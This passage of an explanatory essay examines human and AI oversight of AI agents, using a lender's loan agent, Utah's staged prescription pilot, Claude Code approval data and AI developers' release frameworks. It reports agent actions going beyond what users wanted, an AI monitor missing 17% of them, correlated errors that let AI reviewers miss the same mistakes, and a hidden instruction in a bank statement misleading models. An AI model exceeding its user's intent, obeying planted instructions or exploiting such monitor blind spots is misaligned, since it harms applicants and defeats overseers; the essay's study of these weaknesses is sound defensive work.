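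The argument that people can't keep up applies mainly to approving an agent's individual steps. Keller's agent takes 10,000 steps a day but refuses only 60 people. At ten minutes each, deciding the refusals would take ten hours a day, which two loan officers could handle comfortably. The lender can therefore afford to have a person decide every refusal, even though it can't afford to have one approve every step.

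The officers would still have to do more than agree with the agent, so they should decide at least some cases before seeing its recommendation. The lender should also test them with planted errors before it relies on their approval. These checks are compatible with making Hale accountable for the whole process, including whether the officers had enough time.

### Loosening approval in stages in Utah

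A firm can also start with individual approval and relax it as evidence builds. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). An AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the AI makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot combines a fixed limit on what the AI can prescribe with oversight that loosens over time.

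The first stage protects patients well if the physician checks properly, but 100 cases provide little evidence about rare errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake once in 200 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 (0.995¹⁰⁰), in which case the second stage would begin with no warning. The chance of seeing none in all 500 is only 8%. This risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the first stage would have to be much longer for drugs that can cause serious harm.

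If the lender copied the idea for Keller's agent, it should base each move between stages on results as well as the number of cases. Hale could have the officers approve the agent's recommendations in advance until fewer than 2% are wrong. The lender should also return to the first stage after a material change to the model, prompt or tools, because the earlier cases are evidence about a different system. It should also tighten oversight when results worsen, for instance if the weekly sample starts to show more errors.

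### How often people approve an agent's requests

Programmers already have a lot of experience approving agents' actions one by one. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before steps such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so that figure doesn't show that users approve carelessly. Judging the approvals would require knowing what share of the harmful requests users refused. But people get used to clicking yes when almost every request is fine, and Anthropic was concerned about this fatigue.

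Many users eventually stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is close to what the FSB calls human-on-the-loop. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so these findings are a poor guide to overseeing agents that handle loans or prescriptions.

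### Whether an AI can be the second reviewer

If human reviewers approve nearly everything, another AI might check more consistently. According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. In the IIF's survey, 81% of firms used AI to automate or support the governance of their AI models. This could include drafting documents or sorting alerts, so some of these firms may not let an AI approve anything.

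In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model decides whether the coding agent may take an action. It receives the user's requests and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This check is more independent than most double-checks in hospitals. In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

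A second reviewer adds much less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and language models often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options.

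Suppose the lender has two models read each payslip and accepts the income if they agree. If both misread the same 100 payslips and give the same wrong figure for 60 of them, the comparison reveals only 40 of the errors. The other 60 look more trustworthy because the models agreed. The rate of matching errors on real payslips could be quite different from the rate on multiple-choice tests, so the lender would have to measure it itself.

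Using a different supplier helps, but perhaps not enough. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend, and also finds that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Both studies tested models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's models miss fewer errors overall but are more likely to miss the same ones.

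A hidden instruction in a bank statement can mislead both models if both read it. A second AI would be more useful to the lender if it checked different evidence, such as a direct feed from the applicant's employer, instead of reading the same document again. Ordinary software can also catch some errors that language models share, such as by checking that twelve months' pay adds up to the annual figure. Rao should control the reviewing model's prompt, because Keller's department could otherwise make it more lenient.

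An AI reviewer can catch errors, and software can block an action until the AI's check passes, so together they can help stop one person from acting alone. But even a very accurate AI can't be held accountable for the decision. A regulator can fine Hale or end his career in banking, and he can explain himself to a refused applicant. An AI has no income or career to lose, and switching it off wouldn't punish anyone. The FSB holds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. If the lender replaces a loan officer with a reviewing model, it should record who chose that model, who tested it and who accepted its error rate.

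### Who approves a new model at the AI developers

The company that supplies the lender's language model makes its own release decisions. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. This resembles the split between Rao's recommendation and Hale's approval, except that at OpenAI the people most responsible for the company's commercial success make the final decision.

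Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 gave the final decision on whether to proceed to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust that helps choose its members before going ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause and introducing regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

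Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 is less specific about individuals. When a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model is released. As with any committee approval, outsiders can't tell from the decision which members agreed.

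All three companies publish reports with test results and descriptions of safeguards for their major models. These reports generally don't include a signed approval, the approvers' reasons or any dissent. Outsiders can test a model once it is available, but they have few ways to check whether the reviewers had enough time or whether anyone overruled them.

Some partial checks exist. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in October 2025 and gave its own opinion of the reasoning. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require an independent audit of each release decision. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate general-purpose models by evaluating them itself,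 but it doesn't countersign every release.

A developer's approval would help Hale little with his own decision. The developer may have thoroughly tested whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, but it hasn't tested whether the model can read the payslips of people with ten months of credit history, so Rao still has to test that.
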